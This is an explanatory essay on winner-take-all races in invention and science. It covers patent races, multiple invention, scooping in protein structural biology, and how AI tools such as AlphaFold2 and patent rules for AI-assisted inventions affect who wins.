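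Neither prediction held up. A drug company's spending on a research program depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before. Cockburn reports no correlation with rivals' spending, while Cockburn and Henderson called the correlation weak in their 1994 paper. Companies also seemed to benefit from their rivals' success. A company whose competitors were 10 percent more productive than average was about 2 percent more productive, measured in important patents per research dollar. Cockburn and Henderson conclude that companies learn from each other's discoveries. Cockburn adds that drug research offers many prizes instead of one.

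The researchers' adjustments may not have fully accounted for the way a promising area of biology can make every company in it more productive at once. The study covers only drug discovery, not the expensive clinical trials that follow. Cockburn also points out that spending would look uncorrelated if followers had already given up because a rival had too large a head start.

Later drugs of the same type are not always wasteful either, because patients differ in their responses and side effects, and doctors often try several before finding one that suits a patient.

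### How soon someone else would have invented it

A winner adds little if somebody else was about to make the same invention. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases in which people independently made the same invention, and argues from them that no invention depends on a single inventor once the conditions are in place. Later researchers tried to measure how often this happens by counting such cases within a defined set of inventions.

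Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, checked about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases, more than one inventor had described a workable version or made a serious effort to build one, and in 72, more than one had succeeded or come close. This makes multiple invention common, but less common than Lemley believes, since he considers it nearly universal.

Many of Potter's multiples were also not close races. The transistor counts as a multiple because a physicist had filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs. Lemley cites the historian Joel Mokyr's argument that simultaneous invention becomes more common as more people gain access to the same knowledge, but Potter found no clear rise over the period.

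For ordinary inventions, the rates are much lower. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* estimates that at most about 8 percent of patented inventions are reinvented over the following decade. About 14 percent of patents from 1999 to 2007 later served as grounds for rejecting another application as not new, and Clancy estimates that at most 57 percent of those rejections were serious enough to block the application. Formal disputes over who invented first suggest that only 0.02 percent of patents involve simultaneous invention, but few firms would pay for such a dispute. Thompson and Kuhn's 10 percent is higher than Clancy's estimate partly because it includes partly overlapping inventions.

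The table uses these rates to make a rough estimate of what the winner adds, applying the earlier formula with a discount rate of 5 percent. The lowest rate of rediscovery is Clancy's figure for patents, the middle one is in the range Clancy gives for scientific papers, and the highest is Clancy's illustration for an important idea.

| Chance per year that somebody else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody does within 20 years | Winner's contribution, as a share of the discovery's value |
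|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 85% | 86% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 66% |
| 10% | 12% | 32% |

The inventor of an ordinary invention may deserve most of the credit for its existence. The winner adds less when an idea looks valuable in advance, because more people pursue it. Clancy notes that the patents most often cited, renewed or fought over in court are also the most likely to block a later application.

The calculation assumes a constant yearly chance of rediscovery, but that chance may rise as related knowledge grows. It can also stay low for a long time, even when the problem interests capable researchers. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve. After the Cold War, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

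### Copying, secrecy and head starts

A rival can also catch up by copying. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly rivals learned about their plans and products, and reported the answers in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

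Copying a product costs money even when the copier knows how it works. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products and found that copying one cost, on average, about 65 percent as much as developing it and took about 70 percent as long. A patent typically raised the cost of copying by only 11 percent, but by about 30 percent for drugs. Competitors copied about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

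Research managers often rate patents below other kinds of protection. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research executives at American companies for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, often called the Yale survey. The executives generally thought that getting to market early, learning from production, and good sales and service protected a new product better than a patent did.

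*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, reports a Carnegie Mellon University survey of 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories about their recent innovations. On average, the laboratories considered a head start effective protection for 53 percent of their new products, secrecy for 51 percent and patents for 35 percent. In drugs and medical equipment, the figure for patents was at least 50 percent.

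The surveys record managers' opinions, not profits, and patents that are effective for only a third of products may still be very valuable for those products. But if most firms rely mainly on head starts and secrecy, finishing just ahead of a rival is usually worth little.

### Whether it pays to enter a market first

Early studies suggested that the first firm in a market keeps a large advantage. *Sources of Market Pioneer Advantages in Consumer Goods Industries* (Robinson and Fornell, 1985) found that pioneers averaged a market share of 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants.

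Those figures came from a database of established businesses, which mostly left out pioneers that had failed. Companies also self-reported whether they had been pioneers, and a successful company may easily forget a small firm that came before it.

Golder and Tellis (1993) tried to avoid both problems in *Pioneer Advantage* by tracing the history of 50 product categories through accounts written at the time. Nearly half of the pioneers had failed, and pioneers' average market share was only about 10 percent. The firms that led while the markets were first growing did much better, though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

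The first company to sell a product may not have invented it, and some of these pioneers had no patent to protect them. Still, a 13-year gap is evidence against the idea that a head start usually determines who wins the market.

### Which industries come closest

Drug discovery comes closest to winner-take-all, at least for a single molecule. Patents are unusually effective there, and a competitor that independently finds the same molecule a month later cannot sell it without the winner's permission. The race for a whole type of drug is less winner-take-all because a rival can patent another molecule that does much the same job. There are a dozen ACE inhibitors, for example.

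Computing and communications have the most patent races, even though patents in these fields are generally thought to be harder to enforce. Thompson and Kuhn suggest that this may be why the races are so common. Losing a race does a firm less harm if the winner's patent won't stop it from continuing its work, whereas a biotechnology firm that expects to lose may prefer not to start. They offer other explanations, including that inventions in computing may be smaller steps, and that expensive research may have left fewer competitors in fields such as pharmaceuticals.

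## What coming second costs in science

A scientist can legally publish a result that somebody else published last week, so the loser of a scientific race loses only what editors, readers and employers choose to withhold. Records from one field of biology suggest that the second team to finish gets almost half of the credit, although economists have usually assumed that it gets none.

### Why science rewards the first

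Priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first, began partly as a way to get scientists to publish. In the seventeenth century, many kept their results secret for fear of theft. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1970), describes how Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the *Philosophical Transactions*, won them over by offering prompt publication, which put their claims on record. Scientists still fought over priority. When Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both claimed to have invented calculus, Newton, who was president of the Royal Society, appointed the committee that judged the dispute and packed it with his own supporters.

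Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 "multiples", discoveries that two or more scientists made independently. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92 percent led to a bitter dispute over priority. The share fell to 72 percent in the eighteenth century and 33 percent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton's explanation is that scientists had come to expect rivals to reach the same result, so they were slower to suspect theft. They still cared about priority. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) mentions a biographer who wrote that questions of priority bored Sigmund Freud, but Merton and Barber had found more than 150 occasions on which Freud took an interest in them.

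Like Ogburn and Thomas, Merton thought that multiples showed discoveries to be almost inevitable under the right conditions. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this on 12,564 influential papers, each of which had drawn citations away from the older paper it relied on most. They treated papers that displaced the same older paper as versions of one discovery. They conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples, but not in the pattern Merton's mathematical model predicts. A few discoveries, they find, have far more discoverers than independent chance would produce. The method is loose because two papers can displace the same older work without making the same discovery.

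One reason economists give for crediting only the first of several people close to a discovery is that making it again adds little to what everyone already knows. In a 1994 article, Dasgupta and David added a practical reason. Once a result is public, a second team cannot prove that it would have got there without help, so a generous reward for coming second would also reward copying.

The main weakness of this argument is that scientists can prove they had a result by a certain date if they leave a dated record. Merton describes a race between the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and Georges Bouligand that ended in a dead heat. Bouligand had left his results with the French Academy in a sealed envelope one day before Wiener sent a short note for publication.

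Merton also doubted that duplicate work is wasteful. Nobody knows how many scientists must work on a hard problem to make a solution likely, so a funder that pays only one team to avoid duplication may end up with no discovery. A discovery made by several people is also less likely to go unnoticed by those who could use it.

### Whether the rule spreads scientists well

Philosophers have defended the priority rule as a way of spreading scientists across projects. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit may serve science better than scientists who all pursue the most promising approach, because credit-seekers will avoid crowded approaches.

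Suppose nine equally good laboratories want to solve a problem, and only one of two methods can work. The first method has a two-thirds chance of being right. Each laboratory that uses the right method has a 30 percent chance of solving the problem, and if several succeed, each is equally likely to be first. If all nine choose the first method, the chance that at least one solves the problem is 64 percent. If each laboratory instead chooses the method that gives it the best chance of winning the credit, seven choose the first method and two the second, and the chance of a solution rises to 78 percent.

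A planner could do slightly better, reaching 81 percent, by assigning five laboratories to the first method and four to the second. Laboratories seeking credit crowd the popular method a little too much because each newcomer takes part of its expected credit from the others. Firms in the patent-race models overspend for the same reason.

Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the priority rule also works better than a scheme that rewards every team that succeeds. If two methods might both work, such a scheme would draw too many people to the weaker one, where they would often be rewarded for a result that the stronger method had already produced. Under the priority rule they would get nothing for that result, so more of them would join the stronger method.

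This defense treats a second success as worthless, which is doubtful when the first result might be wrong. Both philosophers also assume that scientists have a fair idea of the odds and of who else is working on what. In a secretive field, scientists often learn of a rival only when the rival publishes.

### How a protein archive reveals races

Structural biology is a secretive field. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by crystallizing a protein, firing X-rays at the crystals and building a model from the resulting pattern. Working out one structure can take years. The shape itself cannot be patented, so researchers compete mainly for credit.

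Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified races using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Most journals require researchers to upload a structure before publishing a paper on it. The archive keeps the upload confidential until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, or for a year if no paper appears. If two teams upload the same or a very similar protein before either upload becomes public, both must have finished without seeing the other's structure. The archive therefore works rather like Bouligand's sealed envelope.

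In Hill and Stein's study, the team whose structure comes out first wins and the other is scooped. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving just under 5 percent of all projects. They left out races in which the teams finished less than two weeks apart.

In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on an enzyme complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure on March 27, 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine published in *Science* in June, while Leiden's paper was still under review. Leiden's paper came out two months later in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, with a nearly identical structure. Over the next five years it received 39 citations, compared with 52 for Irvine's.

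Comparing winners with losers shows the effect of losing only if the two groups were otherwise alike, and they nearly were. Teams from the 50 top-ranked universities made up 28 percent of winners and 22 percent of losers, but based on the teams' track records, the winners could be expected to get only about 6 percent more citations. The two groups' structures were of about the same quality. Adjusting for the teams' characteristics hardly changed the results, so luck probably decided most of these races.

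### What the loser keeps

Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations over five years than the papers that beat them. Winners averaged 29 citations, which implies about 23 for losers, so losers received 44 percent of the combined citations. Hill and Stein therefore say that these races are far from winner-take-all.

Losing similarly reduced a paper's chance of appearing in a leading journal. About 32 percent of winners appeared in one of the ten top journals, and losing lowered that share by 6 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. But 88 percent of winning projects led to a publication of some kind, and the share for losing projects was less than 3 percentage points lower.

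Most of the lost citations seem to result from editors turning scooped papers down, rather than from readers passing over them. Where both teams published, the loser's paper had 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer when both papers appeared in the same journal. Top journals did sometimes print scooped papers, but 90 percent of those were already under review when the rival's paper came out, and often they had already been accepted. Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty. In 2018 the editors of *PLoS Biology* agreed to consider scooped papers, writing that coming second is still an "incredible achievement".

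The size of the lead also matters. Papers published within about a month of each other were cited equally often, while a loser eight months behind was cited only about half as often as the winner. Some of this gap may arise because weaker papers take longer to publish. In this respect, credit for a protein structure seems to work more like a head start in a market than like a patent.

These figures cover only teams that had finished their work. Hill and Stein also looked at 1,778 projects in which the team had collected its X-ray data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to publish than teams that lost after uploading. They used the time to add more structures and to write more about what the protein does. They were also more likely to build their model from a similar one already in the archive, which in many cases was probably the winner's.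 Even so, they received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners. Teams that gave up before uploading anything don't appear in the records, so the average loser probably keeps somewhat less than 44 percent.

### What scientists expect to lose

Scientists think losing is much worse than this. In 2019 Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had beaten them with a paper in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with the archive's records, first for all projects and then for those most like the imagined one. In that second group, the loss came early and at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

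| | Scientists' estimate | All records | Most similar records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after getting scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 822 people replied, 9 percent of those invited, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to answer. They may also have had a broader idea of getting scooped than Hill and Stein, who count only structures of closely related proteins. Even so, the gap is large enough that some of the pessimism must be real. Scientists decide how fast to work and how much to tell their colleagues based on what they think they could lose, so they can behave as if a race were winner-take-all even when its results are winner-take-most.

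### Finishing sooner and doing it worse

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after whoever first described it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether competition encourages such work on protein structures. In their model, scientists can improve a project by working on it for longer, but this gives an unseen rival more time to publish first. The most important projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush those most.

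Hill and Stein measured each project's potential by using facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the structure would get. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 percent more likely to be in a race than projects at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, but their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality scores leave little room for opinion because they measure things like how fine a detail the X-ray data can show.

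Competition seems to be at least part of the reason that quality falls as a protein's potential rises. Important proteins might also be harder to work on, but when Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, it made little difference. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which the government funds to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and they publish only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other teams. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as steeply with potential in their work, but it fell less steeply.

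As in Tiokhin and Derex's tile-guessing game, some of the time saved seems to have come from stopping early.

Later teams usually produced better structures of the same proteins and made up most of the loss in quality, but they nearly always had to run a whole new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein use the structural genomics groups as a stand-in for a planner who cares about knowledge but not about who produces it. On that basis, they estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions about costs. Some teams might have repeated the work anyway as equipment improved.

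We have to weigh this cost against the benefit of getting important structures two months sooner. At the 5 percent discount rate in the earlier examples, a two-month delay reduces a discovery's value by a little under 1 percent. If waiting two months would save one repeat experiment, the wait is worthwhile unless the structure is worth more than about $14 million. Few structures can be worth that much, but those that matter for an urgent new drug might be, and they are also the ones scientists rush.

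### How far other fields resemble this one

Getting scooped is a common experience across science. Hill and Stein cite a 1974 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom in which nearly two thirds of scientists said they had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately or very concerned about it in their current work. These results can be consistent with the low rate of scooping in the protein archive. If each project has a 3 percent chance of being scooped, a scientist who completes 35 projects has a 66 percent chance of being scooped at least once.

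Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they described projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how much competition each project faced. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that rushing also happens outside protein research.

The 56 to 44 split of citations may not hold outside structural biology. Hill and Stein point out that a protein has one right structure, which makes two papers about it close substitutes. Two economists who study the minimum wage are likely to use different data and methods, so the second paper still adds something new and might lose less. In pure mathematics the second finisher might lose more, because a sound proof needs no replication. Mathematicians were arguing over credit in 2026. Publishing customs also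 differ between fields. About 80 percent of the structural biologists in the survey rarely or never shared a draft before journal publication. In a field where everyone posts drafts, rivals find out about each other earlier and have more time to change course.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a method of finding simultaneous discoveries in physics by looking for papers with nearly the same place in the citation record. Of 80 papers the researchers checked by hand, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries whose authors mentioned their rivals. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers. The method selects for such cases, so these numbers don't show how common they are in physics. They also don't measure what the second team lost.

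Even in structural biology the split may have changed. The records end in 2017, before AI could predict the shapes of most proteins.

### Whether credit goes to those who already have it

How two competing teams split the citations depends on their reputations as well as on which came first. Hill and Stein classed teams as better-known or lesser-known by the citations that their track records and universities would predict. When the two teams had similar reputations, the winner got about 55 percent of the pair's citations. A better-known team that beat a lesser-known one got 65 percent. A lesser-known team that beat a better-known one got fewer citations than the team it had beaten, with 46 percent of the total.

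When a lesser-known team races a better-known one, winning raises its share from 35 to 46 percent. Reputation makes a bigger difference, since better-known teams that win these uneven races get 65 percent, compared with 46 percent for lesser-known winners. The better-known teams did not produce noticeably better structures. They may have written clearer papers or given more talks, but Hill and Stein think that busy readers and editors use a team's reputation as a guide to quality.

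Merton described this pattern in 1968 and named it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have much receiving more. When two scientists make the same discovery, the more famous one tends to get the credit. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton connects this with cumulative advantage, in which early success brings attention and resources that make later success easier. This would support the claim that whoever wins one race tends to win the next.

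It is hard to test whether winning a race helps a scientist's later career, because a scientist who succeeds twice may simply be good. Close races make the test easier, since luck decides many of them. Hill and Stein found that in the five years after a race, scooped scientists received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work than the scientists who had beaten them. Among those who had been publishing for seven years or less, the gap was 34 percent. These scooped newcomers were also 12 percent less likely to publish again in the life sciences. Scientists who stop publishing get no citations for new work, so those who left may account for a good part of the newcomers' lost citations. Hill and Stein found no clear change in the number of papers that scooped scientists wrote. Over ten years, the effects were smaller and too imprecise to rely on.

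Grants provide a cleaner test. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) compares young researchers in the Netherlands whose review scores for an early-career grant fell just above the funding cutoff with those whose scores fell just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, but over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the winners had earned this by doing better work with the first grant, so having won a grant seems to have helped in itself. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often for later grants, much as followers in the race models give up when they fall behind.

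The disadvantage of losing need not be permanent. Hill and Stein cite a 2019 study by Wang, Jones and Wang in which scientists who were refused a grant but carried on were no less productive in the long run. However, some of those refused had left science, and losing a grant is different from losing a race to a discovery.

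## Who gains when researchers use AI

An AI tool that speeds up research changes who is likely to win a race only if it raises some labs' hazard rates by a larger factor than others'. It may help weak labs more by supplying skills they lack, or strong labs more because they have the data and computing power to use it fully.

Suppose a strong lab has a hazard rate of 0.3 a year and a weak lab has 0.1, in a race where past work doesn't raise a lab's chance of success.

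| What AI does | Strong lab's hazard | Weak lab's hazard | Strong lab's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Multiplies both hazards by five | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Multiplies only the strong lab's hazard by five | 1.5 | 0.1 | 94% |
| Adds 0.4 to both hazards | 0.7 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Adds 0.4 to both and lets in three newcomers with 0.4 each | 0.7 | 0.5 | 29% |

In the last row, AI gives anyone who uses it a hazard of 0.4, even without experience, so newcomers can join the race. The strong lab still has the best chance of any entrant, but it will probably lose. The winner takes the whole prize in every row, so AI can spread victories across more labs without making any single race less winner-take-all.

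By contrast, *Researcher in the Age of AI* (2026), an opinion essay, predicts that once AI makes routine research work easy, success will depend on choosing good problems, and small advantages in judgment will grow into enormous differences in influence. The essay has no data of its own on researchers' careers, and its chart of those careers diverging is only an illustration.

### Races for data

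Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) argue in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that private data could give a few firms a lasting advantage in deep learning, even if everyone has the same algorithms. They call deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, the "invention of a method of invention", a phrase the economist Zvi Griliches first used for hybrid corn. Hybridization let breeders produce many new varieties, and deep learning might similarly help researchers make discoveries in many fields.

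A firm that applies deep learning early may attract customers whose behavior gives it more data, which it can use to improve its product and attract more customers. If the firm also learns disproportionately more from a larger dataset, latecomers may never catch up. Its lead in capability would compound even without a patent. Cockburn and colleagues expect firms in each industry to race for this lead.

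Cockburn and colleagues also describe how AI can have the opposite effect and make it easier to enter the field. Where data and algorithms are freely available, a newcomer can rent computing power instead of hiring a large team of specialists. They therefore suggest policies that encourage companies and public bodies to share important datasets.

Cockburn and colleagues found little concentration at the time. More than 20 firms were doing serious research on self-driving cars, and none had a decisive advantage. Ownership of AI patents was also widely spread. In each group of applications, such as medicine or communications, ownership was about as concentrated as if 27 to 129 owners, depending on the group, had held equal shares of the patents. But Cockburn and colleagues suspected that so many firms were competing because the firms expected the eventual winners to have a lot of market power.

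In data on American companies from the 2010s, growth linked to AI investment went mainly to larger firms, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. The data cover AI used in products and everyday business as well as in research, so they don't show that large firms were winning more research races.

### How far firms reach

AI may also affect how ambitious firms' research is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models a firm that invents by combining two existing ideas and chooses how far apart those ideas are. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but a successful combination is worth more. The inventor has a monopoly until somebody makes the next invention.

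A monopoly is worth its yearly profit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly risk that a rival displaces it. A monopoly that earns $10 million a year is worth $100 million if both are 5 percent. If AI helps rivals so much that the risk of displacement rises to 20 percent, the monopoly is worth only $40 million.

In the model, AI carries out a given share of research tasks. This makes research cheaper and raises the chance of success, especially for distant combinations, which encourages firms to be bolder. But Bazzichi and colleagues also assume that a bold invention opens up more opportunities for later inventors, so more rivals enter and the bold inventor loses its monopoly sooner. More automation can make firms less bold only under this assumption.

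The paper's main result is that automation can make research bolder at first and then more cautious. With the paper's baseline values, boldness peaks when AI does about 80 percent of the tasks. In a variant where bold inventions open up more opportunities and new entrants interfere less with each other, it peaks at about 25 percent.

The later fall is much larger in the variant than in the baseline. Solving the model's equations with the baseline values shows that the chosen distance between ideas nearly doubles by the peak, then falls by only about 1 percent as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In the variant, the distance rises by a little over half, then falls by about three quarters, to well below its level without AI. The values are illustrative, not estimated, so the results show that rivalry could make AI-assisted research more cautious, but not whether it will.

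Research can become more cautious without slowing progress. In the baseline case, the growth rate of knowledge keeps rising as automation increases, because inventions come more often. In the variant, growth is fastest when AI does about 70 percent of the tasks. Firms in the model are usually more cautious than is best for society, because they consider the risk that successors will displace them but not what those successors will contribute.

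All the firms in this model can use the same AI at the same price, so the model doesn't cover cases where a few firms have better tools. Winning one race also gives a firm no advantage in the next. Bazzichi and colleagues point out that a small number of companies decide the price and availability of real AI tools. They also cite models by the economist Joshua Gans in which the order is reversed, so that limited AI encourages incremental research and only highly capable AI encourages novelty.

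### Scientists who adopt AI

Scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to detect the use of AI from a paper's title and abstract, and it identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

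Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.8 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others. But teams that used AI had fewer junior members, an average of two compared with almost three on other teams.

These comparisons probably overstate how much AI helped scientists. Hao and colleagues counted a scientist as an adopter if any of their papers used AI, and people who publish a lot have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 0.75 percent chance of using AI, a scientist with five papers would have a 4 percent chance of counting as an adopter, and one with 50 papers would have a 31 percent chance. Adopters still had an advantage when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers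 accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

In the same study, a sample of AI papers in a field typically covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics than a sample of other papers, measured by how similar the papers' content was. Data availability seemed to be the main reason, since scientists used AI most where data was plentiful. This also favors some fields over others. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) similarly contrasts biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where the anomalies that could lead to a new theory are rare.

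Crowding around the same topics could produce more races. Papers that built on the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite each other than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues also found that some papers with very similar content didn't cite each other, which suggests that teams were unknowingly doing overlapping work.

Citations were also somewhat more concentrated among AI papers. On a scale from 0 (every paper gets the same number) to 1 (one paper gets them all), AI papers scored 0.754 and other papers 0.690. These scores measure how citations are divided among papers in general, not between the first and second teams to make the same discovery. Most of the data comes from before chatbots, when using AI in research usually required some technical skill.

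### Whether weaker researchers catch up

Studies of customer support and professional writing have found that AI helps less experienced workers most. If the same were true in research, AI would narrow the gap between weak and strong labs. But researchers also have to judge which of the AI's suggestions are worth testing. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence from drug discovery that companies with deep knowledge of a field gain more, because they can weed out false leads.

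One widely reported result should be disregarded. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had greatly helped the best scientists at a materials company and done little for the weakest. MIT disavowed the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

Structural biology offers a better test because everyone got the same tool at once. In July 2021, Google DeepMind made freely available hundreds of thousands of protein structures that its AI system AlphaFold2 had predicted from genetic sequences, often with close to experimental accuracy. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists before and after AlphaFold2 appeared. Structural biologists didn't publish more papers, but their new projects received 10 percent more citations and they published 4 percent more in high-impact journals.

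The gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely to use AlphaFold2 successfully, even though it was free. Lead authors on protein-structure papers also became more experienced on average, which suggests that it got harder for newcomers to lead projects. Yu's comparison doesn't show why the stronger scientists benefited more. They may have had better judgment, more computing staff or more projects on which to try AlphaFold2.

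### What free protein structures did to the races

Scientists used to race each other to be first with a protein's structure, and free AI predictions haven't made those races pointless so far. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that scientists kept solving structures by experiment at the same rate. Journals, including *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*, kept publishing them at about the same rate, so the credit for solving a structure doesn't seem to have collapsed.

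Near the end of the period, more than 60 percent of newly deposited structures relied on data that teams had collected after AlphaFold2's predictions came out, so scientists were not just finishing old projects. Many structural biologists argue that experiments still reveal things the predictions miss, such as how a protein changes shape when a drug binds to it. Hill and Stein add that experts may keep doing experiments because that is the work they were trained to do.

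AlphaFold2 did make the experiments easier. A common shortcut for interpreting X-ray data is to start from a similar known structure. Among proteins with no similar structure in the archive, the share of X-ray projects using this shortcut rose from just under 50 percent to about 70 percent. A team working on an unfamiliar protein used to lack this starting point unless another team had published a similar structure. Now every team can start from the same prediction, which removes one advantage that an earlier success could give.

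Free predictions also drew other biologists to neglected proteins. Before AlphaFold2, only 8 percent of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure. Hill and Stein estimate that basic research on the rest rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no similar rise in early drug research, though their estimates are imprecise and drug companies keep much of this work secret.

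Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached a less encouraging conclusion by comparing proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts badly. They estimate that its release raised the number of experimental structures by 41 percent for a protein whose entire structure it predicts with high confidence. Further work on proteins that scientists had already studied rose by 64 percent and accounted for all of the increase. The number of proteins solved for the first time didn't increase, and those that were solved tended to be close relatives of proteins with known structures.

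Hill and Stein found an increase in papers about what proteins do, while Mohnen and Gans counted experimental structures, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A free structure prediction can encourage cell biologists to study an unfamiliar protein but give structural biologists less reason to be the first to determine its structure experimentally. The 41 percent increase is also relative to badly predicted proteins, so it is compatible with a flat total if some work shifted from those proteins to well-predicted ones.

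Other researchers disagree about the direction of the shift, so it is unclear whether races became more or less crowded. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Qian in which structural biologists moved away from very well-predicted proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also use AlphaFold2's release to challenge the worry that AI narrows scientists' attention.

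AlphaFold2 was unusually well suited to narrowing the gap between researchers, because its predictions were free and it was trained on a public archive. A company that trains a similar system on private data can keep the results to itself.

### Whether AI-assisted inventions can win patents

Patents make races winner-take-all by law, so patent offices partly decide how much AI users can gain. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) states that only a human can be an inventor in the United States. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same test to every invention. To qualify, a person must have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", not just a general goal or research plan.

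A scientist who uses AI to check a design easily meets this rule, but the rule is harder to apply when the AI produces the whole solution and a person only recognizes that it is good. Noonan's law-firm guide, *AI-Generated Inventions*, advises that a human must have conceived the elements claimed in the patent. The patent office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so doubts may not surface until a rival challenges the patent in court.

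The rule can also cause a company to lose a patent race. Inventors often file in one country first and use that date when they apply elsewhere. The US office won't accept the earlier date if the foreign application names an AI system as the only inventor. A company that filed abroad months before a rival could then lose if the rival filed before the company's US application.

An invention must also not be obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary specialist whom patent lawyers call the PHOSITA. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, asks whether every invention would become obvious if this specialist could use AI. For now, the US patent office assumes that the specialist does not have AI. Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that officials said the AI tools their examiners use apply the conventional standard, though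 the office is watching the courts.

An invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to an imaginary specialist in the field. Firms with the best AI could benefit whether or not courts and patent offices assume that this specialist uses AI. If the specialist has no AI, a firm with plenty of computing power can patent many things that its AI finds easily, and whoever runs the search first gets the rights. If the specialist has ordinary AI, those easy inventions no longer qualify, but a small firm with ordinary tools may then struggle to invent anything that does. A firm with a better, unreleased model would have less trouble.

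AI-generated text could make patents harder for everyone to get. To be patented, an invention has to be new compared with the prior art, meaning what was already publicly known. If AI-generated descriptions count as prior art, someone could publish millions of possible inventions and block later patents on them, even if nobody had built or tested any. Solve Intelligence's *Attention Is All You Need* recounts that the US patent office asked for public comments on this in April 2024.

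How strong patents should be depends on whether AI lowers the cost of invention or the cost of imitation more. In a comment published with the chapter by Cockburn and colleagues, the economist Matthew Mitchell argues that cheaper invention often weakens the case for strong patents, because inventors have smaller costs to recover, while cheaper imitation usually strengthens it. Bazzichi and colleagues give a reason to keep protection strong even when AI makes invention cheaper: firms that expect to lose their monopoly quickly may stop attempting ambitious research.

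## Discovery races run with AI in 2026

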